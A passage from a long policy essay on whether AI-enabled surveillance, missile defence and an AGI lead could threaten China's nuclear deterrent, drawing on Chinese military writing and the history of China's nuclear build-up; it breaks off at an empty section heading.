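Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the expected number of survivors by four-fifths. For the smaller force, it raises the chance of a complete success from 8 to 60 per cent. The missile defence has the same effect, because it intercepts four-fifths of the missiles that would otherwise arrive. China can counter both by building more launchers, which is roughly what it has done.

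These figures again assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that an attack on communications stops every crew from receiving the order. For 200 launchers and a 95 per cent kill rate, the chance of no retaliation then rises from 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 20. More independent ways of sending the order would reduce that chance, but more launchers would not.

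Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. A 95 per cent kill rate might mean that the attacker reliably misses about one truck in twenty. It might also mean a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying all 50 trucks, and a 5 per cent chance that new decoys or a change of routine defeat the search completely. The average number of survivors is 2.5 either way, but in the second case the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of facing 50 missiles.

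AI probably makes the all-or-nothing pattern more likely, because a single model that reads every image may make the same mistake about every truck, while a hundred human analysts would make different mistakes. An attacker could reduce this risk by using several systems with different sensors and training data, if it knew that they would not all fail together.

American missile defence today is far weaker than the one in the table. Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired four at each of 11 incoming missiles, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, again assuming that each shot was independent, but it would have no interceptors left for a twelfth.

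Interceptors in orbit, which are part of the American plan known as Golden Dome, have the further difficulty that only some can reach a missile at a given moment, while the rest are over other parts of the world. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) bases its estimates on the "absentee ratio", which compares the number in range with the total in orbit. If one in 50 were in range, stopping 100 missiles with one shot each would take 5,000 interceptors. China could make this problem worse by launching many missiles at once from the same silo field.

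Decoys are the other traditional objection to missile defence, since they are much cheaper than interceptors. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* suggests that analysts may have been too sure that decoys would defeat defences. Much of the literature relies on an assessment about 25 years old, and American-built defences in Ukraine have since intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. Those missiles were not intercontinental, so the experience may not apply to a Chinese attack on the United States. AI could help sort warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that China has a strong incentive to falsify.

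### What a large lead in AI might change

Everything so far concerns AI that does a particular job, such as recognising a truck. Horowitz's article covers only this kind of AI, not AGI. The strongest recent argument that AI could make a disarming strike possible depends on AI with a broader ability, though not on superintelligence.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is hopeless. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the country with better AI can afford to build more interceptors than its rival has missiles. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, mainly by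 doing the work of engineers and administrators.

A country with such an advantage could build radar and laser satellites to look for submarines and trucks, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and a vast number of interceptors, with about 100,000 in space, as Pimpale suggests in his longer essay. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and so make leaders more willing to attack. He estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this once its lead in AI was large enough.

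This argument is better than most because it doesn't rely on an unknown invention and its parts reinforce one another. With good missile defence, for example, the attacker no longer has to find every truck. The software may also be ready sooner than Pimpale expects. He predicts that AI will complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but AI agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

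His cost figures don't support a tenfold saving, however. He takes them from two American rocket companies, where research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, a two- to threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too, citing a satellite instrument that sells for more than $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Cheaper components would help, but someone would still have to test the hardware, and he concedes that experiments would eventually limit the pace.

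China would also have to stay behind in AI throughout. Pimpale put the American lead at about seven months when he wrote the longer essay. If the lead stayed that size, Chinese engineers would have similar tools well before the United States had finished a two-year building programme. He expects the lead to grow as governments impose more secrecy and AI speeds up its own development. China could also keep building missiles. Since 2019 it has added an average of about 47 warheads a year, and at that rate it would add between 90 and 240 in two to five years. Pimpale accepts that this would work for a while, but thinks the country with better AI could eventually outspend China.

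A sudden jump to AGI or superintelligence would leave China less time to adapt. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt. Foreign governments would see new satellites and missile defences going up, but they might not see an improvement in the software that reads data the United States already collects. Such an improvement seems the most worrying possibility for China, because it could give the United States an advantage without any visible construction.

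Even then, the American military would have to test the system, change its plans and persuade a president to rely on it. Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of the technical problems may be impossible for any computer to solve, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) treats the idea that superintelligence could temporarily make a disarming strike possible as an example of the hype about military AI. That description fits the more confident claims, but nobody knows enough about AGI to rule the idea out.

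### Real vulnerability and lost confidence

An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of destroying every missile has a 40 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Whether that risk deters an attack depends on the leader and on what is at stake. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes the optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Wu's results fit this view, since China's deterrent was far from assured in all three years he tested and nobody attacked it, though that might also be because no American or Soviet leader wanted to.

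Some American strategists think that destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile even if some get through, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This policy is known as damage limitation. AI that could find 90 per cent of China's launchers would be quite valuable for this purpose, though of little use to a planner who wanted to be certain of destroying them all. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should keep a damage-limitation ability against China. They report that Chinese experts distrusted Washington because it would not say whether it accepted that each country was vulnerable to the other.

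China could also lose confidence in its deterrent without becoming any more vulnerable. Li's study gives the example of American radar satellites meant to follow mobile missiles, a system he thought would not work. He feared that if the United States announced that it did work, American leaders might take more risks in a crisis. Chinese leaders who believed the announcement might keep warheads on their missile trucks, which would make an accident or a theft more likely. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) expect a similar reaction from countries that fear AI attacks on their command systems. Such countries may cut the number of steps it takes to launch.

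China could also be vulnerable without knowing it. If American software became able to find the trucks, China would have no reason to change its behaviour until it found out.

Horowitz argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and then too little after it disappoints them. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a military might believe that AI has given it an advantage in surveillance and take chances in a crisis. He also expects countries confident that they can retaliate to take fewer risks with AI in their own nuclear systems.

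### Evidence that would help

Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to judge between the arguments about AI and strategic stability. For mobile launchers, the most useful evidence would be a long trial in which one team used real satellites to follow dozens of trucks while trained crews did their best to hide them. The trial would measure how often the searchers knew where all the trucks were at once. If they could locate each of 132 trucks 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would know where all of them were about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, they would know about a quarter of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, nearly nine-tenths of the time. A test in which AI found 95 per cent of the launchers would therefore be very weak evidence that a disarming strike could succeed.

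The threat to China's submarines would be easier to judge with data on how noisy its next class is and how long a drone can follow a submarine that is trying to escape. Judging missile defence requires tests against decoys that the defenders have never seen. Governments that ran such trials would probably keep the results secret, but outsiders can count satellites and interceptors, and watch whether China keeps more of its missile trucks and submarines away from their bases.

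Testing each part of an attack separately would still not show whether an attacker could carry out all of them within the same few minutes. The United States could practise parts of the attack on its own trucks and networks, but it could not rehearse the whole attack against China's without appearing to start a war.

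## How far published writing shows what Chinese leaders think

Chinese leaders would act on what they believe about American AI, regardless of what engineers could prove in a trial. Outsiders have no direct record of those beliefs, so researchers have read large numbers of articles by Chinese officers, engineers and academics. These surveys are good evidence of what specialists worry about, but much weaker evidence of what the few people who control China's nuclear weapons think.

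### What the surveys found

The most relevant survey is CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, which examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020. CSET focused on people who work on the technology because official plans are a poor guide to actual development and may be "cheap talk", which a government can issue without consequence. The Chinese experts most often argued that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

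CSET traces the Chinese experts' specific worries about the United States mainly to non-nuclear systems: an anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and programs for training and decision support. The experts thought such systems could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to respond. Losing command or warning time would matter in a nuclear war, but an officer could have the same worries while thinking only of a conventional war over Taiwan.

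CSET also found that the experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because he had secret photographs from spy planes. Someone who reads only Chinese journals could misjudge Xi Jinping's views, just as someone who read only American newspapers would have misjudged Eisenhower's.

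The overestimates are relative to public reporting, so they would look smaller if secret American programmes were more advanced than that reporting shows. They are also old, and American AI might now exceed a description that overstated it in 2018.

For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) searched China's largest academic database for titles containing both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事). The search found 140 articles, totaling more than 800,000 characters. Ninety of them mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The writers admire American AI and worry about China falling further behind, but they talk about catching up rather than overtaking. Zeng notes that most writers on this subject are enthusiasts for military AI, and that the articles do not represent the PLA's official position.

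Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, examined Chinese writing on deterrence rather than on AI. They found that many Chinese authors had lost confidence in China's ability to deter a nuclear attack. Their summary of American threats lists missile defence, fast long-range strike weapons, and operations in space and cyberspace that could be combined with other forces, but not AI. Chinese authors who worry about deterrence in general may therefore give AI much less weight than a search for articles about AI would suggest.

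The same survey found a small but persistent debate about whether no first use would always be enough, though most Chinese scholars and policymakers still supported it. None of the authors wanted to match the American arsenal, but some recommended or implied measures including space and cyber weapons that could support a pre-emptive attack. The articles on AI contain nothing as close to advice on striking first.

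| Survey | Chinese material | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, on future weapons | 58 articles, 2016–2020 | Journal articles by officers, engineers and academics |
| CSET, on obstacles to military AI | 59 articles, 2020–2022 | Journal articles by PLA officers and other defence experts |
| Zeng | 140 articles, 1988–2022 | Two words in the title |
| Kaufman and Waidelich | About four dozen texts, mostly 2017–2022 | Texts they judged to reflect the range of debate |
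| Su and Yuan | Translated extracts, published in 2023 | One or more quotations to illustrate each point |
| Saalman | Official documents and secondary sources, to early 2026 | A comparison with India and the United States |
| Yuan | Chinese and Western sources, to 2026 | A "preliminary assessment" |

Four surveys report how many texts they cover. None goes beyond 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the first CSET survey ends in 2020. The three later ones do not measure how common any view is. So none of the four can show whether fear of American AI has grown since AI systems began to do long tasks on their own.

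### Gaps in selection and translation

Zeng's search would have missed Jia and Wang's 2020 article, the fullest Chinese argument that AI will have little effect on nuclear deterrence, because its title contains 智能 ("intelligent") but not 军事 ("military"). This matters little for Zeng's study of views of American military AI, but it makes the 140 articles unsuitable for estimating how many Chinese scholars doubt that AI threatens nuclear deterrence.

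Su and Yuan include the doubters and describe Chinese opinion on stability as divided. But they chose passages to illustrate points, so the number of passages expressing alarm doesn't show how many Chinese specialists are alarmed.

Translation can make a writer sound more aggressive. In one passage that Su and Yuan print in both languages, the Chinese author writes that the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear force in one blow would undermine the effectiveness of nuclear deterrence (破坏核威慑的有效性). In their English version, this ability "will destroy the nuclear power of the opponent". Readers can catch the mistake by comparing the two versions, which they can't do when a survey quotes only in English.

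It can also be hard to tell whose opinion a passage contains. Another of Su and Yuan's extracts, which begins "The United States believes", describes a world in which the leader in technology takes everything and might blackmail weaker countries or attack them by surprise. The author is explaining American policy and may or may not agree with it, so the passage is not clear evidence that Chinese analysts fear a decisive American lead.

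Yuan writes in his 2026 brief that, from Beijing's perspective, American military AI would undermine crisis stability and drive an arms race. The footnote for this claim reads only "Chinese sources here", presumably a placeholder he meant to replace. For his point that a rival's AI is hard to predict, he cites one article by Zhang Dongdong and one by the American scholar Michael Horowitz. Yuan also co-wrote the 2023 bibliography, and his list of AI's benefits for the PLA closely follows the one there, so the two works don't independently confirm each other.

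### Censorship and foreign readers

The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, complains that Chinese officials give little meaningful detail about nuclear weapons and that Party propaganda about them can be almost impenetrable. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Tong Zhao describes strong pressure on specialists outside government to support Xi's views. They criticise foreign governments more often than before and rarely examine China's own policies. Around 2016 there was a modest debate about whether China needed a larger nuclear force, but Xi's interest in having one made the debate irrelevant.

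Chinese analysts can fairly safely publish an article about the danger of American AI, but not one calling China's new silos a waste of money. The number of articles warning about American AI therefore partly reflects what the political system rewards. Censors might also block a proposal to sabotage American data centres, so the lack of published proposals is only weak evidence that nobody in Beijing has considered it.

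Some Chinese military writing is meant for Americans. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explained why in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an interview about her book on Chinese strategy. A government has to reveal something about its weapons to make its deterrent threats credible. The PLA also has to teach its own officers, and until at least ten years ago anyone could buy some of its books in Chinese shops.

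Writing with foreign readers in mind could distort the message in either direction. A government trying to deter Washington would want to say that its missiles are safe, while one seeking limits on American weapons would want to say that its own missiles are in danger. Both reassuring and alarming articles could therefore be written partly to influence foreign readers.

### American arguments in Chinese journals

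The two PLA analysts in Su and Yuan's collection who followed James Johnson's 2019 article list three uses of AI: improving command systems, tracking targets better, and making nuclear missiles more accurate and harder to jam. In the translated passage, they do not say how any of this would affect China's own forces, so we can tell that they had read Johnson but not whether they thought China's deterrent was in danger.

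This kind of borrowing is common. Cunningham found Chinese journal articles on military AI that cite Horowitz in English footnotes. Horowitz, who was also in the ChinaTalk conversation, recalled someone from China telling him at a conference, "We read all of your things." Cunningham thinks the PLA studies the United States because it is the most likely serious opponent and has the best military to learn from. Borrowing is also easier because most Chinese people learn English at school and the American military publishes a great deal.

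Cai cited the RAND report, as did Jia and Wang on the other side of the Chinese debate. CSET's survey also cites it when advising Washington to think carefully before building a system to track Chinese missile trucks. So an American survey of Chinese articles is not always independent of the American studies that shaped them.

Chinese authors reveal more when they add something of their own. Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA wargaming specialist who later co-wrote the PLA Daily article on AGI, also co-wrote the most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140 articles, which was about the Go program AlphaGo. In another article from 2016, Hu argued that a military can catch up in machinery by buying equipment and in information technology by spending enough time on it, but that AI is different because "war may not give you time to catch up."

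That is close to the Western idea of a decisive lead, and Hu wrote it nine years before the MAIM paper. He concluded that the PLA should not be impatient for success but could not sit still either. He was urging it to develop AI rather than to stop the Americans from doing so.

### Which texts carry most weight

A text's authority depends on who approved it and whether anyone has to act on it. For nuclear policy, a reasonable ranking is:

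1. Xi's orders and speeches, especially those to the military. He has the power to decide, but outsiders see only fragments, such as his reported remarks in 2012 about "asymmetric strategic counterbalance capabilities".
2. White papers and agreements with other governments. These commit the state in public, though officials write them partly to persuade foreigners.
3. PLA textbooks and teaching materials, which shape how officers plan and train. A textbook can be influential without being an order.
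4. Signed articles in PLA Daily. The editors found them acceptable, but the opinions belong to the authors.
5. Journal articles by officers and defence engineers, who may know how the forces work and may also teach future commanders.
6. Articles by civilian academics and commentators, who usually have the least access to secrets.

Less authoritative texts are sometimes more candid. Cunningham used leaked teaching materials from China's missile force that discuss lowering the threshold for nuclear use and sending nuclear signals in a crisis, which China would not admit to in a white paper. But she warns that good evidence is lacking for the past two decades, the whole period in which AI has mattered.

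Official texts say very little about AI and nuclear weapons. Saalman found that China ranks second in publications on the subject, far behind the United States. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a leading PLA textbook, contains few details even about ordinary nuclear command. The November 2025 white paper names AI as one of several technologies unsettling strategic stability. The more specific fear that AI will find China's missile trucks and submarines appears mostly in sources from the bottom three levels of the ranking. The Chinese debate about AGI and striking first appears only in those sources.

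### Who makes nuclear decisions

Xi has ultimate authority over a nuclear launch, according to a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, reported in The Washington Times (2024). He chairs the Central Military Commission, the only body that can order a launch. Drawing on the same study, Saalman writes that the order would probably go straight from the Commission to the launch units. The officers who run China's regional commands would probably have no say.

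Jacob Stokes's *Assessing China's Nuclear Decision-Making* (CNAS, 2025) examines China's nuclear decisions through three "lenses": the leadership, the weapons and the organisations that run them, and official policy. Stokes thinks Xi probably believes that nuclear weapons bring prestige and are becoming more important, but is less sure what Xi thinks they can achieve. If prestige is a large part of the motive, China's nuclear build-up is weaker evidence that it fears American sensors.

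Under the second lens, Stokes argues that a larger arsenal gives leaders new options, which may change their intentions over time. They would have to carry out those options through military organisations that are often corrupt. On official policy, he thinks Beijing's claim to avoid arms races may win it influence in poorer countries. But China's published promises would be least reliable in a major war over Taiwan, when outsiders would most want to rely on them, because Chinese leaders would then have huge incentives to reinterpret or abandon no first use.

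Zhao's account suggests that expert opinion has little influence, and it is not one of Stokes's three lenses. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not know that China was expanding its force until foreign researchers revealed it. Even then, many general security specialists dismissed the reports of new silo fields as Western disinformation. A Chinese professor who writes about whether AI could defeat those silos is therefore probably relying on public information.

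Senior officials can also be unaware of parts of China's nuclear policy. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) recalls that Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, told a conference in 2019 that launch on warning would be incompatible with no first use. Fu apparently did not know that China was already pursuing launch on warning. Zhao concludes from his own conversations that senior diplomats are often unaware of authoritative PLA documents that discuss threatening nuclear use to deter conventional strikes. Such a diplomat could therefore mislead an American negotiator about China's policy without meaning to.

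Much of this evidence comes only from Zhao, a former Beijing researcher who now works in Washington and relies partly on private conversations. Still, Fu made his remark to an international audience, and he seems unlikely to have volunteered something that contradicted the PLA's plans.

Military specialists seem to have more influence on China's leaders than academics do. According to Zhao, China's early nuclear scientists could speak directly to its leaders, and many later supported arms control, but their influence has declined while the military's has grown. In the limited debate over building more silos, the military prevailed over some senior civilians who had doubts. This suggests that officers who fear American AI are more likely to be heard than academics who think the fear is exaggerated.

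Enthusiasm for military AI has reached the top of the PLA. Su and Yuan quote Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicting that AI would lead to "a profound military revolution". He was talking about the PLA's opportunity to overtake its rivals, so the quotation does not show that the Commission has ever discussed whether AI could be used to disarm China.

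### Ideas that leaders could use in a crisis

Articles that leaders never read can still affect what they do. In a crisis, Xi would depend on officers to tell him what was happening and what his options were, and those officers would draw on ideas they had learned years earlier. Zhao says Chinese leaders usually give the military general instructions, and that officials tend to go further than they think Xi wants. An officer told only to protect the deterrent from new technology might therefore take the details from PLA journals.

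Cunningham gives an example of an idea whose value China's leaders saw only years after it was proposed. In the late 1980s, they asked the missile force, which then had only nuclear weapons, what it would do in a local war. The force proposed acquiring conventional missiles, largely to keep itself relevant. After the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996, the leaders came to see these missiles as a way to threaten a stronger enemy. Someone who had read the missile force's early arguments would have had a useful clue about what China later did.

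But in the same years the leaders rejected the other obvious option, which was to threaten to use nuclear weapons first. Officers continued to discuss it, and one wrote a dissertation on what a first-use campaign might look like, including a nuclear explosion in space if a war over Taiwan was going badly. Cunningham believes this officer is now a deputy base commander. The leaked teaching materials, however, describe nuclear signals without describing a first-use attack to follow them. China's civilian leaders set the policy, so officers can't change it themselves.

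Published writing is therefore a better guide to the options leaders might hear about than to the one they would choose. If AI seemed to be making China's missiles easier to find, leaders' advisers could find arguments for building more missiles, hiding them better, launching on warning, negotiating, or staying calm because the danger was exaggerated. They would find almost no published writing about attacking American AI companies.

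The lack of published discussion of an attack is more reassuring for some kinds of attack than for others. Cunningham and Horowitz agree that nuclear first use would be hard to improvise, because crews would have to act outside their training. Its absence from the teaching materials was therefore more significant than its absence from journals, at least while those materials were current. Hackers could damage an American AI training run without a published doctrine, and any plans to do so would be secret.

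### Evidence that would change the assessment

Alarmed articles in Chinese journals are weak evidence that Xi seriously fears American AI could disarm China. Officers read American studies and get credit for warning about American weapons, so they might write such articles even if he doesn't have this fear. As a rough illustration, suppose there is an even chance that he has it, and that the chance of seeing alarmed articles is 90 per cent if he does and 80 per cent if he doesn't. Finding them would then raise the chance that he has this fear only from 50 to 53 per cent.

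Expensive or risky actions could be much more informative than published writing. Suppose China began keeping warheads on its missile trucks soon after an American advance in AI surveillance, and that the chance of this was 30 per cent if Xi feared for China's deterrent and 5 per cent if he did not. An analyst who had thought it 50 per cent likely that Xi was afraid would then raise that estimate to 86 per cent. In practice the 5 per cent figure might be higher, since China could have other reasons for the change, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

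Military purchases are easier to observe. CSET has studied 2,857 Chinese defence contract notices related to AI from 2023 and 2024. A similar study could look for orders of decoys, radar-absorbing covers and spare communications for the missile force. A sharp rise would suggest that someone who controls military spending was worried about the missiles being found, especially if the notices mentioned AI. The study would miss secret contracts, so finding no increase would prove much less.

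The best written evidence would be a speech by Xi to the Central Military Commission, or a new PLA textbook, stating whether AI threatens China's ability to retaliate. If the text also said that China must prevent a rival from building AGI, the prediction that Beijing would escalate would become much more credible. A leaked assessment that dismissed the danger would be strong evidence against that prediction. Stokes wants Washington to commission an intelligence assessment of how Xi sees specific nuclear crises, which might uncover such evidence, though the public would probably not see it.

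Researchers could improve on the present surveys using only published sources. They could collect every Chinese journal article since 2023 on nuclear survivability, whether or not it mentions AI, and count how many authors treat AI as a major threat. They could also record which claims come from American sources and which authors teach at military universities or advise the government. That would show whether fear of AI is spreading among the people most likely to brief Xi, or whether a few academics are still repeating the same American reports.

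## What China did when its deterrent was vulnerable before

For much of the period since 1964, a superpower could have struck China first with a fair chance of escaping retaliation. The way China's leaders responded to that danger is better evidence than journal articles of what they might do if American AI made the deterrent vulnerable again. As far as outsiders know, they never attacked a rival's weapons programme to remove the danger. But they did fight nuclear-armed countries for other reasons, and China now has a different main enemy and better weapons.

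### A small force aimed mainly at Moscow

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after what its leaders saw as nuclear threats during the Korean War and in the Taiwan Strait. Mao Zedong thought a few would be enough. Hui Zhang quotes him telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that "just four hydrogen bombs" could destroy a country like West Germany. His estimate did not account for the weapons an enemy would destroy before China could use them.

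In 1965 China planned to develop four types of missile in eight years. The shortest-range would hit the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest-range, the DF-5, would reach the continental United States. After border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969, China concentrated on being able to strike Moscow and rushed one warhead into production before its proof test. In the 1980s its leaders concluded that they could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped enlarging the force and making material for warheads. By Zhang's account, they did this although China could hardly retaliate against the United States, which was then almost an ally.

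In Wu's model, retaliation was far from assured in 1984, even against the Soviet Union. If he is right, Chinese leaders stopped building at a level that a careful analyst would have called unsafe. They may not have done the calculation, or may have thought a small chance of losing Moscow would deter any Soviet leader.

China's secrecy about the size of its arsenal made an attack harder to plan. Kristensen and colleagues recall that in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 150 to 360 warheads. At the high end of that range, an attacker had to plan for more than twice as many weapons as at the low end. The agency also thought the arsenal could pass 800 warheads by 1994, but it never grew that large. An old notice from the Federation of American Scientists reports a new estimate of about 200 warheads, half the previous figure. Outsiders therefore often overestimated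 the arsenal, which helped to protect China, though an exaggerated estimate can also persuade a rival to build more.

Under Mao, China also protected its weapons plants and other strategic industries by moving them from the coast and the cities into remote mountains, a project called the Third Front. In *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, Leveringhaus describes how the Communist Party now celebrates the Third Front to inspire scientists and ordinary citizens.

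China has fought nuclear powers when its own deterrent was weak or nonexistent. In 1950, when it had no nuclear weapons, it sent troops against American forces in Korea. In March 1969, when it had no missile that could reach Moscow, its soldiers ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao Island. Later that year Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear plants. China moved its leaders out of Beijing, put its forces on alert and agreed to talks about the border.

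Chinese leaders have used force against much stronger nuclear powers, but near China and without targeting the enemy's nuclear weapons or laboratories. When a rival came closest to threatening China's own nuclear programme, they dispersed and negotiated.

### Answers to missile defence and precision weapons

The closest precedent for AGI is probably the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 to research defences that would make nuclear missiles useless. It threatened to neutralise China's deterrent with technology that did not yet exist. Li Bin writes in his Brookings essay that China's long diplomatic campaign against weapons in space grew out of Chinese experts' fear that space would become a battlefield. In March 1986 four Chinese scientists urged the leadership to keep up with such foreign programmes, and China started a national high-technology plan called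 863.

Two years later China tested a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but did not deploy it. The analyst Jonathan Ray sees this as an example of a "technology reserve", in which China matches a rival's technology and then waits to see whether it needs the weapon. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Cheng (2025) points out that China has not handled all its weapons this way. Still, this approach would suit a government that feared an American lead in AGI and wanted to have its own version available.

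Reagan's programme is an imperfect precedent because its target was the Soviet Union and it never came close to working. American missile defence became a more direct problem for China in the late 1990s, when Washington turned to interceptors based on land and at sea. In 1999 the Chinese ambassador Sha Zukang complained publicly about their effect on China's small arsenal. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the treaty banning its land-based medium-range missiles, and China feared that Washington would use such missiles, with conventional warheads, against Chinese nuclear forces.

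China's responses came over several decades, and each dealt with a different weakness.

| Response | Dates and numbers | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about numbers | From the 1980s | An enemy might be sure it had hit everything |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | About 20 in Li's 2007 study, 132 now | An enemy knows where fixed launchers are |
| Missile submarines | In service since 2015, six now | An attack might destroy the forces on land |
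| Silos for solid-fuel missiles | 320 since March 2020: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami, 90 at Yulin | Too few missiles would survive to get past American defences |
| Early-warning satellites | Probably five by early 2025 | An attack might destroy the silos before they fired |

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models an American attack on China's silos with submarine-launched missiles. Even if China fills the new silo fields and keeps warheads on the missiles, the model leaves it with only two or three missiles. The silos are therefore worth much more if China has early-warning satellites that let it launch before the attack lands.

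The warhead count rose later and faster than anything else. The US Defense Department put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024, then reported slower production. Zhang's figure for 2019 is about 290, so part of the apparent tripling may come from a low initial American estimate. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, complains that the department has a bad record of judging this growth.

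China was able to build so many warheads quickly because it already had the designs and much of the material. Kristensen's team think China's existing stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. To add more than 1,000 to today's total by 2035, China would have to produce more fissile material. Its first new fast-breeder reactor, which started at low power in 2023, could supply plutonium, though Beijing says the reactor is civilian.

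### The dispute over why China is building up

Zhang thinks China began its build-up because its main adversary changed. Its force of the 1980s was good enough against the Soviet Union but nearly irrelevant to the United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. During Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, they set the scale of a new force that could survive an American attack and get past American defences.

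Simple arithmetic supports him. In 2019 most of China's warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Suppose 100 warheads could reach it, each on its own missile, and a first strike destroyed 90. On Pimpale's figures, the 44 American interceptors would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping all 10 that remained. If China started with 300 such missiles and lost the same share, 30 would remain, and about 10 of them would get through the same defences.

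Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that American weapons influenced China but doubts that they were the main cause. He points out that China did not rapidly expand its force after 1983 or after 2002, and that American improvements since then have been gradual and fairly predictable. He argues that silos were an expensive way to counter missile defence, because China could have built better decoys or manoeuvring missiles, or launched from directions that American radars cover badly. Russia, which also fears missile defence, chose new kinds of delivery system instead of hundreds of new silos, although it already had a large arsenal, limited by treaty.

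Zhao also found the official reaction odd, because a government arming in response to American missile defences would have had good reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Instead, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later spoke of modernising for "reliability and safety".

His own explanation is political. Xi expected relations with the United States to worsen, and as they did, he came to see an existential threat. Xi also believed that a bigger arsenal would change how Americans saw the balance of power and persuade them to accept China's political system and coexist with it. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites, China could not have been called a major power with significant influence. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of the country's great-power status.

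Some of Zhao's objections are weaker than they look. China had little reason to expand its arsenal against the United States in 1983, when the two countries were cooperating against Moscow. The silence about the silos could reflect China's old policy of secrecy. His comparison with 2002 is harder to answer, because China still expanded slowly then, even though the United States was no longer its partner against Moscow. If every Chinese leader since Mao has valued nuclear weapons for prestige, prestige alone can't explain why the silos appeared under Xi.

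Leveringhaus looks to domestic causes to explain why China took so long to respond to dangers its diplomats had described since the 1990s. At the end of 2015 Xi raised the missile force to a full military service. According to recent reports, its tasks include "counter-balancing" and "winning wars" as well as retaliation. Retirement and tighter political control have shrunk the community of nuclear experts who used to debate policy. She also suggests that Beijing may have learned from how Russia, India and North Korea deal with Washington, but says this influence is poorly understood. Her evidence better explains why nobody slowed the build-up than why China wanted 320 silos.

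Some American analysts emphasise Taiwan instead. Gerald Brown, whose work Cheng summarises, thinks China wants a force that would deter outsiders from intervening and leave it freer to fight a conventional war over Taiwan. The growth in missiles that can hit Guam fits this view, but a force meant to survive an American attack would also deter intervention, so the weapons alone don't show which aim came first.

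Zhang and Zhao agree more than their titles suggest. Both say that Chinese leaders first decided the United States was a dangerous enemy and then found their old force inadequate. Zhang's explanation seems to fit mobile missiles, submarines and early warning better, because these address particular technical weaknesses. Zhao's is more useful for understanding why China built its silos so quickly and didn't publicly explain them.

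AI plays at most a small part in either account. Zhang dates the decision on scale to 2015 and 2016, before the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 and before nearly all the Chinese articles on AI and nuclear deterrence appeared. Fear of AI may have encouraged later work on decoys or communications, but it can't have caused the original decision.

The dispute matters for predicting how China might respond to a large American lead in AGI. If Zhang is right, China would try to find and fix the specific weakness that AGI had created. If Zhao is right, its response would depend more on how hostile Washington seemed, and Xi might order more missiles to show strength even if they did little to counter the new technology.

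### Early warning counterstrike

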